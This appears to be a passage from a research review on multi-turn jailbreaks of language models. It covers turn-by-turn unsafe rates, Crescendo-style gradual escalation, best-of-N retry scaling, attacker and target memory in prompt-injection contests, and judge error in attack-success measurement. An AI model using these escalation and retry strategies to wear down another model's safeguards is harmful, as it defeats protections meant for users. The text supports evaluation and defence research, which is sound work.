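GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 faced the same attacker and gave unsafe replies at about the same rate on the first turn, but by the fourth turn their rates differed by a factor of 19. Claude explicitly called the user's messages manipulative in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth, so it seems to have treated persistence as a warning sign. Although Claude's rate fell, at least 31.8% of its conversations contained an unsafe reply, since that many failed on the first turn, and the inequality in *TRACE* puts the maximum at 74.7%.

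Claude's improvement may also depend on the attacker. When GPT-4o mini was the attacker, about half of its second messages merely restated the request. When Sheoran and Hao used Claude as the attacker instead, Claude's unsafe rate on the second turn was 49.4%, compared with 28.3% with GPT-4o mini. They couldn't follow this comparison further because Claude increasingly refused to write the attacker's messages.

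In Jamil and Schmitt's test, models were much more likely to fail on the second turn than on any other. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 53.7% became unsafe on the second turn, and 16.6% of those still safe after that failed on the third. The failure rate also varied widely between models. After a safe first reply, Grok 4.3 later failed in 24.4% of conversations and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 96.2%. The judge model's safety labels seem reliable, as they agreed with physicians' on 94.3% of a sample.

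Because the messages are fixed, the attacker can't get cleverer as the conversation goes on, but the follow-up questions still differ from the opening one. A question about what doctors usually prescribe sounds like a request for general knowledge, and a model might answer it just as readily if it came first. Putting the stated intention and the follow-up question into a single message would show how much the extra turn itself contributes.

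In a small experiment on stronger models, the successful jailbreaks all came early. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used a specially trained attacker model to pursue five harmful goals against Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. It had one conversation of up to ten rounds for each goal and model. Three judge models scored every reply from 1 (a flat refusal) to 5 (full help). Four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, three on the first round and one on the second. The attacker that Feng and colleagues trained for speed also succeeded early. In the other 11 conversations, scores varied at first and then settled at refusal.

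If those 11 conversations had each had a 5% chance of failing per round from the third round on, about four would have failed by the tenth, but none did. However, the goals and models that failed easily were already out of the sample, and each combination was run only once, so we can't tell whether the remaining combinations became more resistant or were resistant from the start.

The attacker may also have been poor at long conversations, because its training examples had only one turn. In longer trial runs, it gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and began thanking the other model for its insights. Similar drift might help explain why the simulated users in Salmani and Lewis's conversations wrote milder messages later, but it wouldn't explain why the replies became less safe.

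In these studies, the largest change usually comes within the first few turns. What happens afterwards depends on the model, the user and whether the tester continues after a failure. Owiredu-Ashley stopped each conversation at the first jailbreak, so the late rounds include only conversations in which the model had not yet been jailbroken. Salmani and Lewis continued after failures, so many of their late replies come from conversations in which the model had failed much earlier.

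### Earlier concessions

When a model's replies become less safe over a conversation, one explanation is that the model reads its earlier replies before writing the next one, and one concession makes another more likely. Jamil and Schmitt's counts are consistent with this. The third reply was unsafe in 70 to 75% of conversations where the second was unsafe, compared with 15 to 24% where the second wasn't. These are ranges because the published totals aren't detailed enough to calculate exact percentages. The same pattern could also arise because some scenarios are harder to refuse than others.

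A better test is to invent the model's earlier replies while keeping the request the same. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) describes an experiment that did this with a cybersecurity request whose purpose was ambiguous. In 400 matched comparisons, models complied 57.8% of the time after an invented refusal and 81.0% after an invented acceptance. They complied 75.3% of the time with no history, so the refusal lowered compliance by 17.5 points, while the acceptance raised it by only 5.7. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) also reports that inserting refusals into a conversation's history reduces compliance with the same final request.

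This kind of dependence can produce an early rise followed by a plateau. Let *p* be the chance of an unsafe reply after a safe one, *q* the chance after an unsafe one, and $u_t$ the share of unsafe replies on turn *t*. Then

$$u_{t+1} = p(1 - u_t) + q\,u_t$$

and if *p* and *q* stay fixed, the share settles at *p*/(1 − *q* + *p*). With *p* at 10%, *q* at 80% and 5% of first replies unsafe, the rate reaches 29% by the sixth turn and levels off at 33%. The model never becomes more likely to abandon a so far safe conversation after the second turn. The rate rises only because conversations that have gone wrong tend to stay wrong. If *p* and *q* are both low compared with the first-turn rate, the same formula gives a falling curve like Claude's.

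A record of harmful actions may have little effect on strong models unless the instructions also ask for consistency. In *History Anchors*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) gave models 100 scenarios in which the record already contained three harmful actions, then let them choose the next step. With neutral instructions, the strongest models chose an unsafe step less than 4% of the time. Adding one sentence that told them to stay consistent with what came before raised this to between 91% and 98%. When the recorded actions were safe, the rate with the same added sentence was below 7%. These were single choices based on a log of past actions, and a model might weigh its own words in a conversation differently.

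### Diluted instructions

A model's original instructions may also lose influence as the conversation adds more text. *Drift No More?* (2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B had to follow a set of constraints, including a word limit, while the user made conflicting demands about style. It exceeded the limit on the second and third turns, then obeyed it again on the fourth, after a message restated the constraints. The quick recovery suggests that the model could still follow the rule but was giving it too little weight.

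But a word limit isn't a safety rule, and diluted instructions can't explain all the declines. Neither Jamil and Schmitt nor Sheoran and Hao gave the models a system prompt, so there were no written safety instructions to dilute, and the models' refusals came from training. Researchers could test the explanation directly by repeating a safety instruction every few turns and comparing the result with that of a neutral reminder of the same length.

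### Shifts inside the model

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for the change in a model's internal activity. They studied Crescendo, a strategy in which the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the goal in small steps, often by referring to the model's last reply. They tested it on Llama 3 8B and on a version with *circuit breakers*, extra training that disrupts the internal patterns associated with harmful output. In 2024, human testers reached about half their goals against this same defence, RR. It stops most single-turn attacks, but in the 2025 automated tests Crescendo still succeeded in 54.2% of attempts, compared with 64.2% on the original model.

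They first trained a small classifier, called a *probe*, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it was processing a harmful or a harmless reply. The probe was right more than 99% of the time on single-turn examples. They then took the final, harmful reply from each of five successful Crescendo conversations and fed it back to the models unchanged, preceded by one, two, three or more of the latest turns. With more turns included, the probe generally classed fewer of the reply's words as harmful. In four of the five cases, the share dropped sharply as soon as the second turn was included.

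When Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the Crescendo conversation with a blunt statement of its goal, the share classed as harmful rose considerably. They infer that each step of the conversation looks harmless in context, so the model never reaches the internal state that would lead it to refuse.

The experiment also qualifies the idea of self-consistency, since the content of the earlier text may matter more than who wrote it. Presenting the whole conversation as one message from the user, with nothing to mark the earlier replies as the model's own, hardly changed the probe's results. Hiding the text of the earlier replies made the final one look more harmful in some conversations and barely changed it in others.

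The evidence is limited to five conversations, one strategy and two closely related models. The researchers note that the probe may be detecting some other difference between long conversations and the single-turn examples it was trained on. They also didn't alter the internal activity to test whether refusal would return, so the shift may accompany compliance without causing it.

If a harmless-looking approach is what matters, a longer conversation without one should have little effect. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks with its own experiments, supports this. On four models, repeating a refused request with small changes in wording succeeded about as often as asking once, while gradual escalation succeeded more often. Salmani and Lewis's simulated users also persisted, but they wrote their own messages and could change their approach, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

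### Too few long examples in training

Models may also become less safe in longer conversations because most of their safety training consists of single requests. This would be another case of mismatched generalisation, like ciphers and rare languages. Hu and colleagues tested this explanation by training the same 3-billion-parameter model on either single-turn or multi-turn examples. On their multi-turn tests, the safety pass rate was 12.6% before this training, 21.8% after single-turn training and 41.6% after multi-turn training.

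Some of that advantage may arise because the test conversations resemble the multi-turn training examples, since the same process generated both. But their full method, which adds training against an adaptive attacker, also lowered the attack success rate on SafeMT, whose conversations came from another group. The rate fell by 19 percentage points at two turns, 25 at four, 21 at six and 13 at eight.

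## Is a longer conversation more than a series of extra attempts?

A tester can get ten chances at a harmful request by sending it in ten separate conversations or by spending ten turns on it in one. If both methods achieve the same share of the tester's goals, the longer conversation helps only by providing more attempts. To judge this, we need to know what repeated attempts alone would achieve, which depends heavily on how much the requests differ.

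### Success after many separate attempts

In *best-of-N sampling*, an attacker makes *N* attempts at a request and needs only one to work. The attacker may make small random changes to the text each time, or send the same text and rely on the model's replies to vary. *ASR@N* is the share of harmful goals that the attacker reaches at least once in *N* attempts.

Suppose a single attempt at request *i* succeeds with probability $p_i$. All *N* attempts at it fail with probability $(1-p_i)^N$, and averaging over *K* requests gives

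$$\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

If every request has the same rate, this is the same curve as for a constant risk per turn. If the rates differ, success starts at the same average but grows more slowly. Suppose the model complies 18% of the time on half the requests and never on the other half. The average rate is 9%, but ASR@N is only 43% after ten attempts and can never pass 50%. With a 9% rate on every request, it would be 61% after ten attempts and over 99.9% after 100.

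Real requests don't fall into two neat groups. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (not the Feng of *PsychJail*), describe the spread of rates with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Two numbers, α and β, set its shape. The average rate is α/(α + β), and a small α means that many requests have rates close to zero. Averaging the chance of *N* failures over this distribution gives

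$$1-\mathrm{ASR@}N = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(\beta+N)}{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta+N)}$$

where Γ, the gamma function, extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. When *N* is large, the second fraction is close to $N^{-\alpha}$, so

$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha}$$

This is a *power law*: each doubling of *N* shrinks the share of unreached goals by the same factor.

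Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in one of their simulations. With these values, about 30% of requests have a success rate below 1%, and about 11% have a rate above 25%.

| Attempts | ASR@N with varying rates (α = 0.4, β = 4) | ASR@N if every request had a 9% rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

The middle column comes from the exact formula. The power law gives nearly the same results at 100 and 1,000 attempts, but it gives 33% at ten and an impossible negative figure at one, so it is only suitable for large *N*.

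With α at 0.4, halving the share of unreached goals takes nearly six times as many attempts. With α at 0.8, it takes about 2.4 times as many. A small α therefore means slow growth. (Feng and colleagues describe it the other way round in one passage, but their formula for the number of attempts needed agrees with the calculation here.)

The same model predicts how the risk changes from one attempt to the next. Among requests that have withstood *N* attempts, the average chance of success on the next one, called the hazard, is α/(α + β + *N*). In the example, the hazard is 9.1% on the first attempt, 2.8% on the eleventh and 0.4% on the 101st. If turns are only retries, the hazard should fall in the same way over a conversation. If it stays level across a varied set of requests, that is a hint that later turns are riskier than earlier ones. For Liao and colleagues' AI companions, the hazard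 barely changed over the first five turns, although the models and scenarios differed widely. The conversation may therefore have had some effect, even though a constant risk reproduces the total number of failures.

### Predicting a thousand attempts from a hundred

To test their model, Feng and colleagues made repeated attempts at 159 HarmBench requests, using three kinds of attack, two target models and two judges. They used 100 attempts per request to predict ASR@1000 and then compared the prediction with the measured value. First they estimated α from how unevenly the successes were spread over the requests. Then they extended the curve from the last point they had measured, at *n* = 100:

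$$\mathrm{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The predictions missed by an average of 1.66 percentage points over the 12 combinations. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for independent attempts, missed by 12.04 points. The simpler method is inaccurate when successes are rare. If a request has a true success rate of 0.5%, there is a 61% chance that 100 attempts will all fail, and the simpler method then predicts that the request will never succeed. In 1,000 attempts, the request would have a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once.

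Which of two attacks does better can change as the number of attempts, *N*, grows. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack called ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write additions to a request, did better on the first attempt than small random changes to the text. The random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 93% of the goals, compared with 75% for ADV-LLM. For example, an attack that always works on 30% of goals and never on the rest stays at 30% however often the attacker repeats it, while an attack with a 10% chance on every goal at each attempt reaches 34% by the fourth. Saying that one attack is stronger than another therefore means little without the number of attempts.

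Large values of *N* also magnify the effect of the judge's mistakes, since one false alarm is enough to count a goal as reached. Suppose a judge wrongly marks 1% of refusals as harmful, at random. After 100 attempts per goal, the measured ASR would be 63% for a model that refused every time. Feng and colleagues treat the judge's randomness as part of each attempt. This is fine for predicting the ASR that the same judge would produce, but someone still has to read the responses marked as successes to check that they are harmful.

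### Does the curve follow a power law?

*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that the exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts instead of staying fixed at α. Its model uses mathematics from the physics of glass. Each request has a barrier, and an attempt's chance of success falls exponentially with the barrier's height. The heights follow a bell curve, which leaves fewer extremely resistant requests than a Beta distribution does, so the last requests succeed sooner.

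Biroli tested this on five open models with three to nine billion parameters, using AdvBench requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each. Predictions from the first 100 attempts held up at 10,000. For one of the models, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, the fitted values imply that the exponent rises from roughly 0.5 at 100 attempts to 1.5 at 10,000, and that about 37% of the goals are still unreached after 100 attempts. If the exponent stayed at 0.5, about 4% would be left after 10,000 attempts, but with the rising exponent only about 0.4% would be.

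The disagreement matters less for a tenfold extrapolation like Feng and colleagues' than for a hundredfold one. Their predictions were too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in only two, which is the direction Biroli's model would suggest. But this is weak evidence, because the errors were mostly small and the combinations shared the same requests. Biroli's experiments are also limited, because most of them add noise to the numbers that represent the request inside the model, which only someone running the model on their own hardware can do. However, the pattern also held for random changes to the text itself.

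Both models assume that an attacker draws every attempt in the same way, regardless of earlier results. Biroli explicitly excludes attacks that revise a message based on those results. In an adaptive conversation, the attacker does revise messages this way, so these curves only describe what would happen if the turns were just retries.

### Checking that the attempts differ

Repeated attempts at a request may not be independent of one another. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found this in their own experiment. One of their attacks sent a fixed text for each request, and they had set the target model's *temperature*, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to zero. Its 100 attempts at each request were therefore the same attempt repeated, apart from small variations in how the hardware did the arithmetic. Every stored reply was genuine, so nothing looked wrong.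 The researchers turned the randomness back on and reran the whole experiment.

As a check, they recommend counting the distinct replies to each request, dividing by *N*, and taking the median over all requests. In their main results after the repair, this median was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a warning but doesn't always mean an error, because a filter that blocks every attempt returns the same refusal each time.

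In a multi-turn test, it makes sense to check the attacker's messages as well. In Sheoran and Hao's medical test, the attacker often just restated its request. A five-turn conversation of that kind contains fewer than five different attempts, so comparing it with five well-varied single messages would be unfair.

### What else comes with another turn

An extra turn gives the attacker another try, lets them react to the model's last reply, and keeps the earlier exchange in the model's context. Most comparisons between single-turn and multi-turn attacks change all three at once.

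*AutoAdv* (Reddy, Zagula and Saban, 2025) is a typical case. It used one model, Grok 3 mini, to disguise harmful requests from AdvBench and send them to other models. If the target refused, the attacker used the reply to write a new message, and the conversation ended at the first success. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 86% of the requests with up to five turns and 35% with one. Reddy and colleagues credit the attacker's ability to adapt, and suggest that long exchanges gradually weaken the model's defences.

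However, the multi-turn version had five tries and the single-turn version had one. Five independent attempts with a 35% chance on every request would reach 88% of the goals, slightly more than AutoAdv did. If the chance varied widely between requests, five attempts would reach far fewer. With α = 0.35 and β = 0.65, for instance, the average rate is still 35%, but ASR@5 is only 60%. So 86% could mean that the conversation added nothing, or that it added 26 points. Five separate single-turn attempts at each request would have shown how much it added. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark that breaks multi-turn attacks into their components, warns that a method may succeed more often simply because it has a larger search budget.

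Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks with the same goals using *MultiBreak*, their benchmark of 10,389 prewritten conversations. The conversations run from two to six turns and cover 2,665 harmful goals. For each conversation length, they had ADV-LLM write single-turn attacks for the same goals. The multi-turn attacks succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the categories where single-turn attacks had done worst, six-turn conversations raised the success rate by up to 44.8 percentage points.

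The attacker in these conversations can't react to the model, so the gap can't come from adaptation during the test. But much of it may come from how Song and colleagues built the benchmark. They generated conversations, tried them on several models and kept those that succeeded. The single-turn attacks came from a different generator and didn't go through the same selection. Song and colleagues also grouped the conversations by how many turns the successful attack had used, so a six-turn group contains goals on which a six-turn attack is already known to work. A category where single-turn attacks had some of their worst results may rank there partly by chance, in which case almost any second method would appear to do better. A fairer test would put single-turn attacks through the same selection, or cut the same conversations short at two, three and four turns.

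Repeating whole conversations can also change which set of attacks succeeds more often. Song and colleagues ran each conversation up to ten times, using their own set and older ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, the conversations that Li and colleagues' human testers wrote in 2024 succeeded 68% of the time on the first run, compared with 38% for RedQueen, a set built from templates. After ten runs, RedQueen's success rate was 89% and that of the human conversations was 83%. With Llama Guard as the judge, the human conversations stayed ahead. A multi-turn attack thus has its own ASR@N curve, and a comparison based on one run of each conversation may not hold for an attacker who can start again.

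### The same message with and without a history

The effect of the earlier turns is easier to see when the final message stays the same. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) wrote 1,500 five-message scripts that begin with harmless questions and lead up to a harmful request. They sent the last message to seven models both after the four earlier turns and by itself. The attacker follows a fixed script and makes the final request once in each condition, so neither retries nor adaptation can explain a difference.

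The table gives their results for the 1,000 scripts about illegal activities. The last column, calculated from the first, gives the highest success rate that five separate attempts with the final message could be expected to reach. They would reach it if every request had the same success rate.

| Model | Final message alone | After four earlier turns | Upper limit for five separate attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
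| GPT-4o mini | 0.7% | 33.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 59.4% | 79.8% |
| GPT-5 | 28.9% | 43.9% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 11.6% | 24.1% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 11.8% | 14.4% | 46.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.3% |

The history raised GPT-4o mini's rate by almost 33 points, about ten times the most that five attempts with the bare message could have achieved. Claude 3 Haiku also exceeded its limit, but that result rests on one success without the history and 17 with it. For GPT-4o and the three GPT-5 models, the earlier turns raised the rate by between 3 and 32 points, but an attacker might have gained as much or more by sending the final message five times. The gain from resending depends on how evenly the successes were spread across requests, which can't be determined from one attempt per request.

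The conversation history hardly affected Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Kumarappan and Mujoo call nearly immune. That may hold only for scripts of this kind, since the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in nearly all of Jamil and Schmitt's medical conversations.

On the 500 scripts that asked for offensive content, the conversation history lowered the success rate from 73.8% to 66.0% for GPT-4o and from 78.8% to 68.2% for GPT-5 Mini, but raised it by 6 to 10 points for the other three GPT models. During preliminary tests, Kumarappan and Mujoo had also noticed that models refused more often when the conversation kept mentioning the sensitive topic. Earlier turns can evidently make a model either more or less likely to refuse.

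This is the cleanest evidence so far that context matters by itself, but it probably overstates the typical effect. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried many versions of their scripts and kept the most effective. They give no sign of tuning the single message to work alone, and a tester with only one message would write a different one. Some multi-turn attacks still work when condensed into a single message. In *One-Shot is Enough*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025) condensed successful human-written conversations this way, and the success rate held up or rose, by as much as 17.5 points, though they counted the best of three condensed versions.

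### When the attacker remembers and the model doesn't

A test can also hide the conversation history from the model while letting the attacker keep it. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) does this with 21 simulated office and software tasks. In one, a model that assists programmers has another user's password in its instructions and must not reveal it. In another, a model that summarises reviews of a scientific paper must not accept forged scores. The attacker gets up to 15 rounds and sees all its earlier messages and the replies. The target starts afresh each round and sees only the newest message, so context built up in its conversation can't explain any rise in success.

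Three models played both roles in 945 contests. The figures show how many contests the attacker had won by each round.

| Rounds allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 as target | GPT-5.4 as target | Gemini 2.5 Pro as target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

At least part of the rise may come from the attackers getting better. They won three of the 945 contests in the first round. At that rate, 15 independent attempts would win at most 4.7% of contests, but the attackers won 11.4%. But with only three first-round wins, the true starting rate could easily be high enough to account for the whole increase.

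Jain and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the attacker's memory. On three of the tasks, with a limit of 15 attempts, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, and one that couldn't won none of 36. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful, because the target had approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but 11 wins against none is still a large difference. Part of the difference may be due to repetition, since an attacker model with no record of what it has sent may send much the same message 15 times. Counting the distinct messages, as Zhang and colleagues do with replies, would show how often that happened. *Reject, Remember, Retry* (Novikova, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also found that memory matters when the query budget is the same. Over five runs, its attacker reached 51.1% of its goals when it kept a record of failed turns and 36.1% when it didn't.

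Giving the target a memory had the opposite effect. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, Jain and colleagues' attacker won 31 of 54 contests (57.4%) against targets that started afresh and 17 of 54 (31.5%) against targets that remembered the earlier rounds. This fits the earlier finding that an invented refusal in the history makes a model less likely to comply. But 12 of the 14 lost wins came from one task, in which the target had to list action points from a meeting and the attacker's wins fell from 13 of 18 to one. Wins fell from 13 to 11 on the password task and stayed at five on the forged reviews.

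The instructions may also have put the attacker at a disadvantage, because they stated that the target would forget everything. Jain and colleagues ran the same contests with instructions written for a continuing conversation. The attacker then won eight of 54 contests against targets with memory and two of 54 against targets without it. Whether memory helps or hurts the target may depend on how the attacker uses it. Still, the best result came from an attacker that knew it was starting a new session each time.

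These tasks differ considerably from ordinary refusal tests. Most involve *prompt injection*, in which the attacker hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email or meeting notes. The model has to decide whose instructions to follow, and a sudden change of story may expose the attacker if the model remembers earlier rounds. Gradual strategies such as Crescendo may lose far more of their effectiveness when the target forgets. The experiment shows that success can rise over many rounds without any build-up of context, but not how often this explains the rise in tests where users openly ask for harmful help.

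### The comparison that would separate context from retries

Yang and colleagues argued in 2025 that repeated sampling may largely explain why multi-turn jailbreaks succeed. Novikova and colleagues think their results are hard to reconcile with this, since attackers with the same number of retries performed very differently depending on what they remembered. That is a good argument that learning from failures helps, but it doesn't show that the learning has to happen within a conversation. Novikova and colleagues leave a comparison with repeated single-turn attempts at the same budget to future work.

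The full comparison would vary the attacker's memory and the target's memory separately.

| | Target sees only the newest message | Target sees the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker sees no replies | Blind separate attempts | Fixed script |
| Attacker sees every reply | Informed separate attempts | Adaptive conversation |

All four versions would use the same harmful goals, the same attacker model and the same number of replies from the target. If informed attempts succeed more often than blind ones, the attacker has learnt from the refusals. If an adaptive conversation does better still, the accumulated context has helped. If it only matches the informed attempts, the conversation is just a convenient way to retry. The fixed script would show whether context helps, as it did against GPT-4o mini, when the attacker can't react. Jain and colleagues have run every version except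 the fixed script, but in separate small experiments and mostly on prompt injection.

The result could be unreliable if the attacker's instructions misstate what the target remembers, or if the tester spends more effort tuning them for one version than for the other. The judge should also see the same amount of text in each version, because it may grade them differently if it reads the whole transcript of a conversation but only the last reply of a separate attempt. Grading is harder when the target gives an answer in pieces over several turns, because the tester would first have to assemble the pieces from the separate attempts.

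The test would also have to be much larger than most so far. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40% and 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 goals in each version, or somewhat fewer if every version uses the same goals. Repeating each version several times per goal would also let the tester measure how much success rates vary between goals, which determines how far retries alone can raise the overall success rate.

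A simpler test needs no second attacker. At every turn of an ordinary conversation, the tester sends the newest message twice, once in the conversation and once by itself to a fresh copy of the model. This extends Kumarappan and Mujoo's method from the last message to all of them, and would show at which turn the history starts to make a difference. If a message doesn't make sense alone, such as "and then?", the tester would have to add a short neutral summary of what came before, and compare the model's reply given the summary with its reply given the real history.

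## How much do the attacker, the budget and the judge decide the result?

The same attack on GPT-5 can have a success rate of 81% or 11%, depending on how many tries the tester allows and which judge grades the replies. Both figures come from *MT-JailBench*, which ran five published multi-turn attacks under common rules. The choice of attacker model also matters, and makes it especially hard to keep a test equally difficult as the models under test improve.

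### Five attacks under common rules

Researchers usually publish a multi-turn attack as a single program with its own turn limit, retry rules and judge. If one program does better than another, readers can't tell which of these was responsible. MT-JailBench rebuilt five such attacks from interchangeable modules so that researchers could change one module at a time.

| Module | What it does |
|---|---|
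| Strategy | Sets the general plan for the conversation |
| Message writing | Turns the plan into the messages the target model receives |
| Rewriting | Revises a message that has failed |
| Flow control | Decides whether to continue, retry, start again or stop |
| Judge | Grades the replies, which can guide the attack as well as score it |

They ran the attacks on 159 HarmBench requests and four target models, and measured the share of requests on which each attack succeeded. Under the generous budget, an attack kept the settings from its original paper and could exchange up to 50 messages and replies with the target. Under the limited budget, it had at most ten exchanges, could retry a turn at most three times and couldn't start over. They scored the attacks both with each attack's own judge and by counting a success only if three different judges all agreed. The results for GPT-5 were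 as follows.

| Attack | Own judge, generous budget | Own judge, limited budget | Three judges, generous budget | Three judges, limited budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 12.0% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 37.7% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 25.8% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

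Chain of Attack's success rate fell 35 points when the budget shrank, and those of X-Teaming and ActorBreaker fell 20 to 25. All three can use extra exchanges to back up or try another approach after a failure. Crescendo stayed near 24%, so the larger budget helped it little. On GPT-4o, its rate rose from 74.2% to 79.3% under the smaller budget, but that is a difference of eight goals and could easily be chance.

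MT-JailBench interprets the losses as a sign that some attacks search inefficiently, which is a fair way to compare attack methods. But the generous budget is more relevant to what a persistent attacker could get out of GPT-5, since a real attacker can also start again. Neither budget gives the true success rate, and a tester who reports only one should say which.

The stricter scoring had an even larger effect on some attacks. Foot-in-the-Door's success rate on GPT-4o fell from 86.8% to 17.6% when all three judges had to agree. Some drop was inevitable, because requiring unanimity can never count more successes than the strictest judge does. The size of the drop shows how much the judges differ, but not which of them was right. A lenient judge may also end an attack too early by accepting a partial answer that stricter judges will reject, when the attack might have gone on to get a full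 one.

### Why the ranking changed

When the attacks used their own judges and generous budgets, Chain of Attack and Foot-in-the-Door were the two strongest against GPT-5, and Crescendo was the weakest. With three judges and the limited budget, X-Teaming came first, Crescendo second and Foot-in-the-Door last. On the other three target models, the same change moved Crescendo from fourth place to first.

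On GPT-5, the judges accounted for most of this change. Limiting only the budget made Foot-in-the-Door and Chain of Attack swap the top two places, and Crescendo and ActorBreaker swap the bottom two. Adding only the three-judge requirement moved Foot-in-the-Door from second place to last and X-Teaming from third to first.

To find out which module mattered most, the team started with Crescendo and replaced its modules one by one with those of other attacks. Message writing made the largest difference, while rewriting and flow control had moderate effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming, the two attacks that did best under the strict rules, both use the target's last reply to write each message, which may be part of the reason. The team kept the best module at each step before testing the next, so they could have missed one that works well only in another combination.

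An attack assembled from the best modules beat both of its source attacks on 19 of 21 target models, which suggests that the findings about modules apply to other models. However, a single judge decided success in that comparison, and both source attacks use a judge of the same kind to guide their conversations. Some of the gain may therefore come from messages that suit this judge.

The team also compared running the same strategy many times, with random variation between runs, to using a different strategy in each run. The two approaches eventually did about equally well, so the number of strategies in a test is a poor guide to how hard the test is.

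### How often is the judge wrong?

A judge can miss harmful replies or flag harmless ones. Let α be the true success rate, TPR (the *true positive rate*) the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR (the *false positive rate*) the share of other replies that it wrongly flags. For a test with one reply per goal, *Comparison requires valid measurement* gives the expected attack success rate as

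$$E(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

Suppose a judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 6% of the rest. If the true rate of harmful replies is 50%, the measured rate is 48%, which is close enough for most purposes. If the true rate is 1%, the measured rate is 6.8%, and about seven out of eight flagged replies are harmless. A judge that is adequate for testing a model that often gives harmful replies can therefore be nearly useless for one that rarely does.

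Estimates of how often judges err vary widely. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six common judges on two sets of human-labelled replies. On the first set, 400 replies that included refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. The best judge, JADES, was right 92.3% of the time and wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attempts as successes. JADES breaks a harmful request into smaller questions and grades the reply on each. Its developers also built the first set, which might favour it, but it did best on the second set as well.

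The second set had 330 replies. None was an outright refusal, but only 73 were successful jailbreaks. The judge from JailbreakBench, another standard test, had an accuracy of 85.5% on this set, compared with 78% for a judge that labels every reply unsuccessful. More than a third of the replies that the JailbreakBench judge flagged as successful were not.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. Its researchers ran five attacks on four open models, used one judge to pick out replies that looked harmful, and collected human labels for 6,642 of them. They then tested four other judges on a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, and on average these judges did only slightly better than chance. The HarmBench classifier correctly judged about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to undisguised requests, and about 58% of the larger Gemma model's.

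The two studies' figures conflict less than they appear to. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the first judge had already removed the obvious refusals, which are the easiest replies to grade. The low accuracy therefore applies only to replies that one judge had already flagged as harmful, not to all replies. But an attack that makes thousands of attempts and needs only one flagged reply will find many of these hard-to-grade replies. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack had the highest success rate by the judge's count, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of flagged replies that people had confirmed as harmful.

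They recommend collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. They also found requests on which the judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong. MT-JailBench's three-judge rule can therefore remove mistakes that only one judge makes, but not mistakes that all three share.

A judge may also score the same reply differently the second time. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the same group as the earlier work on best-of-N sampling, rechecked conversations that Crescendo had stopped because its judge, GPT-4o, rated the attack a success. When GPT-4o scored the same replies again, only 82.8% were still rated successes. Most of the reversals were large, with 71% of them falling to the bottom of a 100-point scale. An attack that uses such a judge after every turn and stops at the first favourable verdict therefore tends to stop on verdicts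 that were favourable by chance.

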